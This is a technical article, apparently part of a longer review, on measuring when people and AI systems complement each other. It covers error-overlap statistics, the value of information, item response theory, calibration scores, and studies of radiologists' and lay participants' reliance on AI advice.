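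Repeated answers can separate these cases. Suppose an AI gets 20 two-option questions wrong and a person gets 14 of them right. The correction for guessing implies that the person knew 8 answers and guessed the other 12, getting 6 right by luck. If they answer again after long enough to forget the questions, they should repeat about 11 of their 14 correct answers: all 8 that they knew and about 3 of the 6 lucky guesses. If they repeat all 14, they knew those answers and were misled on the other 6 rather than guessing, so the pair really could have gained on all 14 questions.

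The AI's answers need the same check, since many models give different answers to the same question on different runs. Shi and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, five times on each of 536 questions, and its verdict changed on 37.9% of them. Its results on four of the runs still predicted fairly well whether the fifth was right, with an AUC of 0.86. Correctness was mostly consistent from run to run on a given question, but a table built from a single run would put a fair number of items in the wrong cell. It is therefore better to average the four shares over several runs.

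### Measuring how far the errors overlap

For given accuracies, the opportunity depends on how often both parties are wrong on the same question. If the committees and Sonnet had made their mistakes independently, both would have been wrong on $0.375 \times 0.347$, or 13.0%, of the questions. They were both wrong on 22.0%, so the opportunity was 12.7% instead of 21.7%.

The phi correlation rescales this excess so that it does not depend on the units:

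$$\phi = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - (1 - A_H)(1 - A_{AI})}{\sqrt{A_H(1 - A_H)\,A_{AI}(1 - A_{AI})}}.$$

It is 0 when errors are independent, positive when they tend to coincide, and negative when they tend to fall on different items. For the table above, it is 0.39.

Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced to compare human and machine vision, starts from agreement instead. Let $c_{obs}$ be the share of items on which the two are both right or both wrong, and let $c_{exp} = A_H A_{AI} + (1 - A_H)(1 - A_{AI})$ be the share expected if their errors were independent. Then

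$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

For the committees and Sonnet, observed agreement is 71.8% and expected agreement is 53.8%, so $\kappa$ is also 0.39. The two measures nearly coincide here because the accuracies are so close. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret $\kappa$ for two equally accurate parties as the share of items on which one would have to copy the other's success or failure, with the rest independent, to produce the observed overlap. The committees behaved roughly as if they had copied Sonnet's result on 39% of the questions.

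Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and image-recognition networks that sorted the same distorted pictures into 16 categories. Errors were more consistent between networks than between people. But consistency between networks and people was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures whose shape and texture came from different objects. Those networks are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

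When the two parties differ in accuracy, their errors cannot coincide completely, which limits how high both measures can go. At accuracies of 70% and 85%, $\kappa$ cannot exceed 0.58 and $\phi$ cannot exceed 0.64. If one party is perfect, $\kappa$ is zero however the other performs. So when a new, more accurate model has a lower $\kappa$ with people, that may only reflect the wider gap in accuracy. Neither measure depends on which wrong answer each party gave. This matters on multiple-choice questions, because different wrong answers show the person that at least one of them is wrong, whereas a matching wrong answer can seem to confirm their own.

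The estimates are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, 95% intervals for $\kappa$ were still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. When they recalculated earlier comparisons with proper intervals, the general gap between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between models did not. They recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing items at random with replacement many times and recalculating $\kappa$ each time.

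A more serious problem for choosing a partner is that a coin scores zero on both measures, so it looks better than most experts. Shi and colleagues found that human committees overlapped less with the models than Sonnet and Gemini did with each other ($\phi$ of 0.41 against 0.60). On the test questions, oracle accuracy was 79.1% for Sonnet paired with people and 74.9% for Sonnet paired with Gemini. They conclude that people offer more complementary information than a second model. That may well be right, but random errors would also lower the overlap and raise the oracle accuracy. If every question had only two options, pairing Sonnet with a coin would give an oracle accuracy of 83.5%.

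### What the other party's information is worth

The coin problem disappears if we ask how much better the best possible decision becomes once the other party's answer is available. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, build a measure on this question. (The ICLR conference lists the work as *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*.) They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of signals goes with each outcome. A signal $V$ can be an AI's prediction, a person's answer, their confidence or a feature of the case. The best expected payoff with that signal is

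$$R(V) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_d \mathbb{E}[S(d, \omega) \mid V]\right],$$

where $\omega$ is the true state, $d$ is the decision and $S$ is the payoff, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (This $R(\cdot)$ is a payoff and has nothing to do with the risk $R$ above.) The complementary information in $V$, given decisions $D$ that someone already makes, is the increase in that best payoff:

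$$\text{ACIV}(V; D) = R(D \cup V) - R(D).$$

With the 80% accurate AI, the best payoff is 0.80 with the coin and 0.80 without it, so the coin is worth nothing.

The radiologist's answers alone also add nothing to the AI's accuracy if the only evidence is the four-cell table, because the best policy is to follow the AI on every disagreement. Now suppose she also says whether she is sure. She is sure on 9 of the 31 disagreements, and on those she is right 6 times and the AI 3 times. On the other 22, she is right twice and the AI 20 times. An ideal decision-maker follows her when she is sure and the AI otherwise, and gets 62 + 6 + 20 = 88 right. Using her answers and confidence together therefore gains 3 points over the AI's 85%, well short of the oracle's 8-point gain.

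The value of the AI's information to the person usually differs from the value of the person's information to the AI. If the radiologist can reach at most 70% using her own answers and confidence, the AI's information could raise that by up to 18 points. A better benchmark score shows that an AI's information is worth more by itself, but *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* points out that someone choosing an assistant needs to know the joint value of the AI's information and the person's.

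To estimate how much a new signal could add to existing decisions, Guo and colleagues train one model to predict the outcome from those decisions alone and a second to predict it from the decisions and the signal. They use each model's predictions to choose the best decision for every case. The estimate is the average difference in payoff between the two sets of choices. The models need testing on cases they were not trained on, because otherwise they fit noise and make the signal look more valuable than it is. A model too simple to find a real pattern makes the signal look less valuable than it is. The method can only use recorded information, so if the radiologist never states her confidence, the estimate leaves out its value.

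The researchers tested the measure by asking 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Participants saw six features of each house, but two had been disguised and rescaled so that people could not interpret them. One AI used all six features, with noise added to limit its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The two AIs were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but the researchers estimated that the first could reduce people's average error by 4.6 percentage points and the second by 2.0.

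People's errors actually fell by 6.24 points with the first AI (95% interval 5.99 to 6.50) and by 5.96 with the second (5.68 to 6.24). Both figures are larger than the estimates because the participants, unlike the ideal decision-maker, had not corrected any consistent bias in their guesses, such as always guessing too low, before the AI's information was added.

The first AI's advantage was in the predicted direction but small, and it came from one version of the interface, which highlighted the features where the AI had information that people lacked. With that version, errors fell by 6.94 points with the first AI and 5.31 with the second. If the groups were of similar size, the averages imply that the second AI did at least as well as the first without the highlighting. The experiment is fairly good evidence that complementary information helps people when they are shown where it is, but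 weak evidence that they find it unaided. The researchers also created the complementarity themselves, by hiding the meaning of two features.

Two applications to existing data are less artificial. On chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues compared five image models with radiologists' written reports, using blood tests for heart problems as the outcome. Every model provided information about the outcome that the reports lacked, and vice versa. The radiologists had presumably not written their reports to predict blood tests, so this understates what they could have contributed if asked to do so.

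The other data came from 5,524 people judging whether videos were deepfakes. Of all the information available in the recorded signals, the AI's predictions contained about 65% and people's own judgements about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their final judgements contained about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions alone. A flickering face was one clue that people had underused, since it added more information to their judgements than to the AI's predictions.

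All these estimates need cases with known outcomes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* analyses what someone can do without such cases, when they know how the AI's estimates relate to their own but not how well they track the truth. Any new information in the AI's estimate would help if they knew both, but since they don't, overlap between the two sets of errors matters again. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, a small adjustment towards the AI's new information is sure to help, provided the AI's estimates track the truth at least a little. If the errors are positively correlated, the adjustment is sure to help only when the person's own estimate is noisy enough. On forecasting questions, telling language models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation between their errors and people's but did not reliably remove it.

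### From the available gain to the achieved gain

A pair can have plenty of complementary information and still waste it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give exact conditions for "synergy", their word for complementarity. Assume first that when person and AI agree, the final decision is the answer they share. Then only the disagreements matter, and the pair achieves complementarity exactly when two conditions hold:

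- Human Correction: among disagreements where the final decision follows the person, the person is right more often than the AI.
- Algorithmic Correction: among disagreements where the final decision follows the AI, the AI is right more often than the person.

The radiologist kept her own answer in 15 disagreements and was right in 6 of them, so Human Correction fails and the pair's accuracy is 9 − 6 = 3 points below the AI's. She switched to the AI's answer in 16 disagreements and the AI was right in 14 of them, so Algorithmic Correction holds and the pair's accuracy is 14 − 2 = 12 points above her own unaided accuracy. People sometimes also reject an answer that they and the AI agreed on, so the general conditions add the cases where both were wrong and the final decision was right, and subtract those where both were right and the final decision was wrong.

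These conditions follow arithmetically from the definition of complementarity and need the final decisions, so they can't predict whether a new pair will succeed. They can be used afterwards to find which kind of disagreement prevented the pair from gaining. Complementary information, by contrast, can be estimated before the person has seen any advice.

Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven clinical studies of sequential advice. Their published counts also let us compare the oracle's gain over the better party with the gain clinicians actually achieved.

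| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Available gain | Achieved gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 14.4 | −3.0 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 9.9 | −3.6 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 16.3 | +9.4 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 9.4 | −5.6 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 8.9 | −0.5 |
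| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 12.0 | +1.6 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 10.2 | +3.4 |

The available gain predicted the achieved gain poorly. The knee study had the second-largest available gain, but its human-AI pairs performed worse than the AI alone. The colorectal study had a smaller available gain, and its pairs achieved a third of it.

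The colorectal study also shows the risk of relying on the correction for guessing. The AI was right on only 44% of the cases that the endoscopists had got wrong, below the 50% expected from guessing if the task has two options, as the analysis assumes. The correction would have made the AI's contribution negative, yet the endoscopists improved, mostly by changing their answers in disagreements where the AI was right. Presumably they had some sense of which of their answers were doubtful.

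In all four studies where complementarity failed, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and Human Correction did not hold. Judging by Campagner and colleagues' counts, the losses came from clinicians who had been wrong and rejected correct advice, which they did between 59% and 84% of the time. In the knee study, radiologists kept a wrong answer against correct advice 238 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 21 times. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in these four studies, clinicians who had been right kept their answer against wrong advice at least 84% of the time, so they were still correcting the AI.

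## Estimating a person's skill and uncertainty

A table of joint results describes items that a person and an AI have already answered. To predict how the person will do on a new item, or to compare people who answered different items, a researcher needs separate estimates of each person's ability and each item's difficulty. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to score tests, estimates both from a record of who answered which item correctly. A second model links a person's chance of being right to the confidence they report.

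### Ability and item difficulty

The theory works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A 75% chance of being right means odds of 3 to 1, so the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Log-odds are 0 at a 50% chance, positive above it and negative below it. They can take any value, so a model can add and subtract abilities and difficulties and still end up with a probability between 0 and 1.

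If $p_{ij}$ is the chance that person $i$ answers item $j$ correctly, then

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = s_j a_i - d_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the person's ability, $d_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $s_j$ is the item's discrimination, meaning how strongly success on it depends on ability.

Suppose a radiologist with ability 1 reads X-rays with discrimination 1. If an X-ray's difficulty is 0, the log-odds of a correct reading are 1 and the chance is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 73%. If the difficulty is 2, the log-odds are −1 and the chance is 27%. Discrimination determines how much the chance of a correct reading differs between strong and weak readers. At difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, readers with abilities of 1 and −1 have chances of 88% and 12%. At discrimination 0.2, their chances are 55% and 45%, so their readings of that X-ray provide almost no evidence about who is better.

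The scale has no natural zero. When every discrimination is 1, adding 1 to all abilities and all difficulties leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers therefore usually set the abilities to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes ability relative to the people tested. A radiologist with ability 1 among trainees may have ability −1 among specialists.

*Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (Bürkner, 2019) shows how to fit several versions of the model with general-purpose software. The simplest gives every item the same discrimination. Another adds a chance $g_j$ of guessing correctly, so the probability becomes $g_j + (1 - g_j)$ times the original one. On a two-option question with $g_j = 0.5$, the 27% chance above rises to 63%. Bürkner's equation also multiplies the item term by the discrimination, so difficulties from different programs may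 not be comparable unless the discriminations are 1.

Bürkner notes that assuming equal discrimination across questions is often unrealistic, but estimating a separate discrimination for each question takes a lot of data. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions. Letting discrimination vary did not reliably improve their predictions of answers left out of the fit. A sensible default is to start with equal discriminations and add complexity only if it improves such predictions.

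### When raw accuracy ranks people wrongly

Suppose a hospital sends its harder X-rays to Ana, who has ability 1, and its easier ones to Ben, who has ability 0. Every X-ray has discrimination 1.

| | Chance on an easy X-ray (difficulty −2) | Chance on a hard X-ray (difficulty 0) | X-rays read | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 73% | 20 easy, 80 hard | 77.5% |
| Ben | 88% | 50% | 80 easy, 20 hard | 80.5% |

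Ana is better on both kinds of X-ray, yet Ben has the higher raw accuracy. An item response model corrects for differences in difficulty between their sets of X-rays, but only if they read some of the same X-rays or a third reader's set overlaps with both. Otherwise, we can't tell from the data whether Ben is a better reader or had easier X-rays. Giving everyone some X-rays in common solves the problem. Random assignment also helps, because it makes the sets equally hard on average.

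A few answers measure ability very poorly. If an item's difficulty is known and its discrimination is 1, $n$ answers at a success rate of $p$ give a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

If a person gets half the items right, the standard error of their estimated ability is 1.15 after 3 answers, 0.4 after 25 and 0.2 after 100. After 3 answers, the error is therefore larger than the standard deviation of ability across people, which is 1. Easy items are less informative, so at a 95% success rate it takes about five times as many answers to reach the same precision.

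### Pulling thin records towards the average

Suppose a group of readers has an average accuracy of 70%, and their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 8 points. One reader gets 9 of 10 items right and another gets 180 of 200. Both score 90%, but the score based on 10 items is much more likely to be luck.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, handled this problem with a formula that weights each person's own result against the group average:

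$$\text{estimate}_i = \frac{\sigma_0^2\, y_i + \sigma_i^2\, \mu_0}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_i^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the person's observed result, $\mu_0$ is the group average, $\sigma_0$ is the true spread between people, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard error of the person's result. For someone near the group average, the standard error is about 14.5 points with 10 items and 3.2 points with 200. The estimates are therefore about 75% for the reader with 10 items and 87% for the reader with 200.

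The spread of true accuracies also has to be estimated from the data. Observed scores vary more than true accuracies because they include sampling error, so Yu and colleagues subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance. If scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and a typical standard error of 9, the true spread is $\sqrt{144 - 81}$, or about 8 points.

A hierarchical Bayesian item response model estimates people's abilities and the item difficulties in one fit, with a range of plausible values for each person's ability. It treats abilities as draws from a common distribution, which it also estimates. Estimates for people with few answers move furthest towards the average and have the widest ranges. This makes the estimates more accurate overall, but it will underrate an excellent newcomer. If the group mixes trainees and specialists, the model should include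 training level, so that each estimate moves towards the average for people with similar training.

### A model of confidence

Two people with the same chance of being right may report very different confidence. The ordered-probit model explains this by how noisily each person senses their chance of being right and where they draw the lines between confidence levels.

Suppose people report low, medium or high confidence. In the model, person $i$ has an internal reading of their chance of being right on item $j$, equal to the true chance plus random noise:

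$$m_{ij} = p_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \sim N(0, \sigma_i^2).$$

They report low confidence if the reading is below a personal threshold $v_{i1}$, high confidence if it is above a second threshold $v_{i2}$, and medium confidence in between. The chance of each report follows from the normal distribution. For high confidence, it is

$$P(\text{high}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{v_{i2} - p_{ij}}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

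where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The three readers below have the same ability, and each reads the two X-rays from the earlier example.

| Reader | Thresholds | Noise ($\sigma$) | Reports high confidence when 73% likely to be right | Reports high confidence when 27% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.15 | 32% | under 1% |
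| Bold | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 81% | 1% |
| Noisy | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.50 | 44% | 14% |

The bold reader reports high confidence far more often than the cautious one on the easier X-ray, although both sense their chances equally well. A system that assumed "high" meant the same from both would misjudge at least one of them. The noisy reader has a different problem, because they sometimes report high confidence on X-rays that they will probably get wrong.

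The fitted model predicts a person's accuracy and confidence on items they have not seen, and models of reliance can use both. In the model, however, confidence depends only on the person's chance of getting an item right, so it is the same whether their answer turns out to be right or wrong. People sometimes notice their own slips, which the model would not capture.

### Calibration and confidence discrimination

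Carla and David each answer 100 questions and get 75 right. Carla always states 75% confidence. David states 95% on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 85% on the other 40, of which 21 are right.

Carla is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help identify which of her answers are wrong. David is badly overconfident, but he has the confidence discrimination that Carla lacks, because the answers he gives with 95% confidence are right much more often than those he gives with 85%. Three scores quantify this difference.

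Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Carla's ECE is 0, and David's is $0.6 \times |0.95 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.85 - 0.525|$, or 16 points. ECE is less coarse than the gap between overall average confidence and accuracy, where overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another.

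ECE is unreliable with few answers. If a perfectly calibrated person gives ten answers at 75% confidence, their observed accuracy will differ from 75% by about 11 percentage points on average. Someone with only ten answers in each confidence group can therefore look poorly calibrated by chance alone.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the same measure as the AUC used earlier to score readers, applied here to confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Carla scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and David scores 0.74. When AUROC is applied to a radiologist's stated probabilities of disease, it measures diagnostic skill, so a report should make clear which version it uses. A fair comparison between people also requires that they answer the same items, because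 a mixture of trivial and impossible questions makes it easy to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. Carla scores 0.188 and David 0.198. If $A$ is overall accuracy, and $w_k$, $c_k$ and $A_k$ are the share of answers, the stated confidence and the accuracy at level $k$, then

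$$\text{Brier} = A(1 - A) - \sum_k w_k (A_k - A)^2 + \sum_k w_k (c_k - A_k)^2.$$

The middle term rewards a person whose accuracy differs between confidence levels, and the last term penalises miscalibration. David starts from 0.188, like Carla. His score improves by 0.034 because his accuracy differs between confidence levels, and worsens by 0.044 because he is overconfident.

People also get their best expected Brier score by reporting their confidence honestly. Someone who is 70% likely to be right expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 if they say 90%. Experimenters can therefore base bonuses on the Brier score without encouraging people to exaggerate their confidence.

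### Recalibration

A system with access to David's record can correct his 95% to 90% and his 85% to 52.5%. This reduces his ECE on those answers to 0 and his Brier score to 0.154, well below Carla's. Carla gives every answer the same confidence, so relabelling it cannot separate her right answers from her wrong ones. David is therefore the more useful partner for a system that decides whose answer to use, despite his overconfidence.

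Isotonic regression can translate stated confidence into estimated accuracy when there are many confidence levels. It assumes only that accuracy never falls as stated confidence rises. It orders the levels, calculates the accuracy at each, and merges neighbouring levels that violate this assumption.

| Stated confidence | Right out of 20 | Observed accuracy | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
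| 60% | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 13 | 65% | 60% |
| 80% | 11 | 55% | 60% |
| 90% | 15 | 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 18 | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy drops between the 70% and 80% levels, so the procedure merges them and gives both their combined accuracy of 24 out of 40. If the merged value had fallen below the first level's 50%, the procedure would have merged that level in too. The result is the non-decreasing set of values with the smallest squared error.

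With only 20 answers per level, these values are still rough. They are perfectly calibrated on those answers partly because they were fitted to them, so a proper test needs new answers. For people with short records, a smooth curve with one or two parameters is safer, and a hierarchical model can use data from other people. Recalibration changes only the number that the system uses. David remains overconfident, and if he makes the final decision, he may still reject advice he should take.

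Training might change that. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which training improved calibration, some with sessions under an hour. One of these, by Haddara and Rahnev (2022), found that feedback reduced bias but did not improve sensitivity. If that holds generally, training could help David more than Carla.

### Why the same answers cannot measure both skill and improvement

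If we subtract each person's accuracy alone from their accuracy with an AI, people who scored lower alone will appear to improve more, even when the AI helps everyone equally. This pattern by itself therefore doesn't show that weaker people gain more from the AI.

Suppose two radiologists both have a true accuracy of 80%, and the AI raises both to 84%. On one set of cases without the AI, one scores 86% and the other 74% by chance. If both then score 84% with the AI, their measured changes are −2 and +10 points. Both truly gained 4 points, but the chance difference in their first scores makes the AI seem to have harmed a stronger radiologist and helped a weaker one.

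Yu and colleagues derive the size of this error. Let $u^*$ and $a^*$ be a radiologist's true average errors without and with the AI, and let $e$ be the measurement noise in the unaided score. If the same cases supply both the unaided error and the improvement, the estimated slope is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(u^* - a^*, u^*) + \text{Var}(e)}{\text{Var}(u^*) + \text{Var}(e)}.$$

The noise appears in the numerator because an unlucky unaided score raises both measured error and measured improvement. If the standard deviation is 8 points for true errors and 4 points for the noise, the slope is $16/80$, or 0.2, even when the AI helps everyone equally.

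Measuring skill on one set of cases and improvement on another removes the noise from the slope's numerator. Where cases are scarce, researchers can measure improvement on one case at a time and skill on all the others. Noise in the denominator still makes a real slope look too small, so it needs a separate correction.

Yu and colleagues analysed 140 radiologists from the Collab-CXR data, measuring error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the expert panel's on a scale of 0 to 100. When they used the same cases to measure both unaided error and the benefit from the AI, each extra point of unaided error was associated with 0.357 points more benefit, a highly significant result. When they used separate cases, the association was no longer significant.

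### The face-judging experiment

Caplin and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2026) planned for this problem. They asked 732 people in the United States to state the probability that the person in each of 160 face photographs was over 21. The people pictured were either 16 to 19 or 23 to 26. Participants had a better chance of a $5 bonus if their stated probability was closer to the truth, and they received no feedback.

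The photographs came in eight blocks of 20. The researchers randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's probability in four of the blocks, while the other 239 never saw it. Everyone worked alone in the remaining four blocks, and Martin later adopted the measures of ability and calibration from those blocks. The calibration score is the negative of his confidence gap, so a higher score means better calibration.

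The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and it raised average accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%. Even so, 68% of those who saw its predictions did worse than they would have by always following them. The benefit varied with both traits:

- Among people with similar calibration, each standard deviation of ability reduced the benefit by 2.2 points (standard error 0.6).
- Among people with similar ability, each standard deviation of calibration increased it by 1.4 points (standard error 0.5).

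According to this model, a person one standard deviation below average in ability and one above in calibration gains nearly 10 points, while someone with the opposite profile gains less than 3.

Calibration did not predict accuracy among people who never saw the AI, which suggests that it wasn't just reflecting the part of ability that a noisy measure misses. When Caplin and colleagues corrected for measurement noise, both associations grew, to −4.8 for ability and 1.8 for calibration, with wider margins of error.

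Whether self-knowledge is what helps is less certain, because lower confidence could have the same effect. About 80% of participants were overconfident. Their calibration score is accuracy minus confidence, so among those with equal accuracy, the better calibrated are the less confident. With an AI this strong, nearly anyone would gain by deferring more, whether they knew their limits or were only modest. A study with a weaker AI would separate the two explanations, because skilled but modest people would then defer too much.

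The results for individual photographs fit either explanation. When the AI was right, each standard deviation of net confidence (average confidence minus accuracy) reduced the benefit of seeing its prediction by 2.5 points. When the AI was wrong, seeing its prediction made people do 17 points worse on average. The harm seemed smaller for more confident people, but that difference could easily be chance. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found a similar role for overconfidence in an online fact-checking experiment. People responded too little to AI predictions, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI.

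Caplin and colleagues also estimated how inequality would change if everyone were perfectly calibrated. They measured inequality as the gap in predicted accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual calibration | 5.84 points | 3.86 points |
| Perfect calibration | 5.80 points | 2.30 points |

The AI reduced the gap by 34%, and the reduction would be 61% if everyone were perfectly calibrated, because people with low ability, who have the most to gain, also tended to be the worst calibrated. However, the researchers randomised only who saw the AI and did not change anyone's calibration. The 61% figure assumes that people trained to be calibrated would use the AI like people who already are, which the study did not test.

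### The pattern among radiologists

Martin, one of Caplin's co-authors, looked for the same pattern in the Collab-CXR data, where the AI's average benefit was small (90.09% to 90.61%). He measured each radiologist's ability and calibration on all of their cases except the one used to measure improvement. As described earlier, each standard deviation of calibration was associated with 0.493 points more improvement. Each standard deviation of ability was associated with 0.685 points less.

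Both figures depend on analysing the traits together. On its own, ability had a coefficient of −0.339, just short of significance ($p = 0.052$), and calibration had one of −0.009, effectively zero. Accurate radiologists also tend to be well calibrated (the coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7 between the traits), so the two associations largely cancel when each trait is analysed alone. A hospital would therefore learn almost nothing from calibration alone about which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance.

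The calibration result also weakens in many of Martin's alternative analyses. The $p$-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none existed.

| Analysis | Radiologists | Calibration coefficient | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 227 | 0.493 | 0.026 |
| Equal weight for each radiologist | 227 | 0.501 | 0.054 |
| Cases without clinical history | 227 | 0.636 | 0.063 |
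| Cases with clinical history | 227 | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| ECE in ten groups instead of the average gap | 227 | 0.363 | 0.238 |
| Design 1 (different cases with and without AI) | 159 | 0.481 | 0.174 |
| Design 2 (same cases, random order) | 33 | 0.153 | 0.302 |
| Design 3 (same cases, always without AI first) | 35 | 0.812 | 0.009 |

The coefficient is positive in every design, but it is largest in Design 3, where the effect of the AI is mixed with that of a second look, and smallest in Design 2, the cleanest comparison. Design 2 has only 33 radiologists, so its estimate is consistent with anything from a slightly harmful association to one nearly as large as the main result. Martin did not preregister the analysis. Overall, the radiology data weakly support Caplin's finding.

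Yu and colleagues found that weaker radiologists did not consistently benefit more, which appears to contradict both studies. But they did not include calibration in their analysis, and Martin's result for ability alone was also inconclusive. The measures also differed, as Yu and colleagues scored the distance between probabilities, while Martin scored yes/no decisions.

Radiologists differed in how the AI affected their accuracy. Its estimated effect ranged from a 1.3-point increase in error to a 1.4-point decrease, while unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not predict these differences, alone or together. Unaided error strongly predicted error with the AI. A hospital can therefore use unaided skill to predict who is likely to be most accurate with the AI, but not who will gain most from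 it. To find that out, Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response to the AI directly, under realistic conditions.

### Ability with the AI as a separate trait

An item response model can include such direct measurements by giving each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann fitted such a model to data from people who answered three questions alone and then nine while chatting with one of two AI models from 2024. Their model also gave each question a separate difficulty for each condition. It predicted answers left out of the fit clearly better with two abilities per person than with one.

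People's ability alone and their ability with the AI had a correlation of 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54). Among people who had answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79), which is probably closer to the truth because it comes from better measurements. Ability alone accounts for about 12% of the variation in ability with the AI at a correlation of 0.34, and about 41% at 0.64. Either way, it leaves much of the variation unexplained. Riedl and Weidmann rightly make no claims about any individual's rank, since each person answered so few questions.

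They also had language models score people's messages for signs that the writer was considering what the AI knew and needed to be told. Higher scores were associated with better results when working with the AI, but not clearly with better results when working alone. This kind of consideration may be part of the separate skill, although people who write such messages could differ in other ways.

People chatting with an AI have to ask good questions as well as judge the answers. When they only receive a recommendation, they differ, apart from skill, mainly in how readily they follow it. Riedl and Weidmann found this in the data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where 1,621 people judged the sentiment of reviews or answered logic questions, some of them with AI recommendations. On the log-odds scale, willingness to defer to the AI had a standard deviation across people of 0.45 to 0.73,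 depending on the task, compared with 0.73 to 0.90 for overall judgement. A person's accuracy with one AI therefore partly reflects how often that AI was right, and could change with a different AI even if their skill stayed the same.

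## Measuring how people rely on advice

Two people with the same skill can get different results from the same AI, because one follows its advice more readily or judges better when to follow it. The radiologist from the first example disagreed with the AI on 31 of 100 X-rays and switched to its answer on 16 of those 31. Five common measures of reliance describe her behaviour as follows.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
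|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the AI's answer, out of 100 | 85% |
| Switching rate | 16 switches in 31 disagreements | 52% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 14 + 6 right decisions in 31 disagreements | 65% |
| Relative AI reliance | 14 switches when only the AI was right, out of 23 | 61% |
| Relative self-reliance | 6 answers kept when only she was right, out of 8 | 75% |

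### Trust ratings and agreement

People's reports of how much they rely on an AI predict their behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared questionnaire scores with what participants did. The scores had a correlation of 0.425 with how often participants followed the AI's recommendation, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to give lower scores.

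Agreement is an observed behaviour, but it mixes reliance with skill. Suppose a person is right on 70% of two-option questions, an AI is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. They give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$$

of the questions, even if the person never sees the AI's answers. If training raises the person's accuracy to 90%, agreement rises to 74%, and a researcher who used it as a measure of reliance would wrongly conclude that the training had made the person more deferential. Overlapping errors also raise agreement. The radiologist and her AI agreed on 69 X-rays before she saw its answers, so only 16 points of her 85% came from following it.

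Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) add in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that when a final decision is wrong, it matters ethically whether the AI's advice led the person to the mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

### Switching after disagreement

The switching rate is the number of times a person changes to the AI's answer, divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. It estimates the probability of switching and excludes cases where the person agreed with the AI before seeing its advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its reliance measures to disagreements for this reason.

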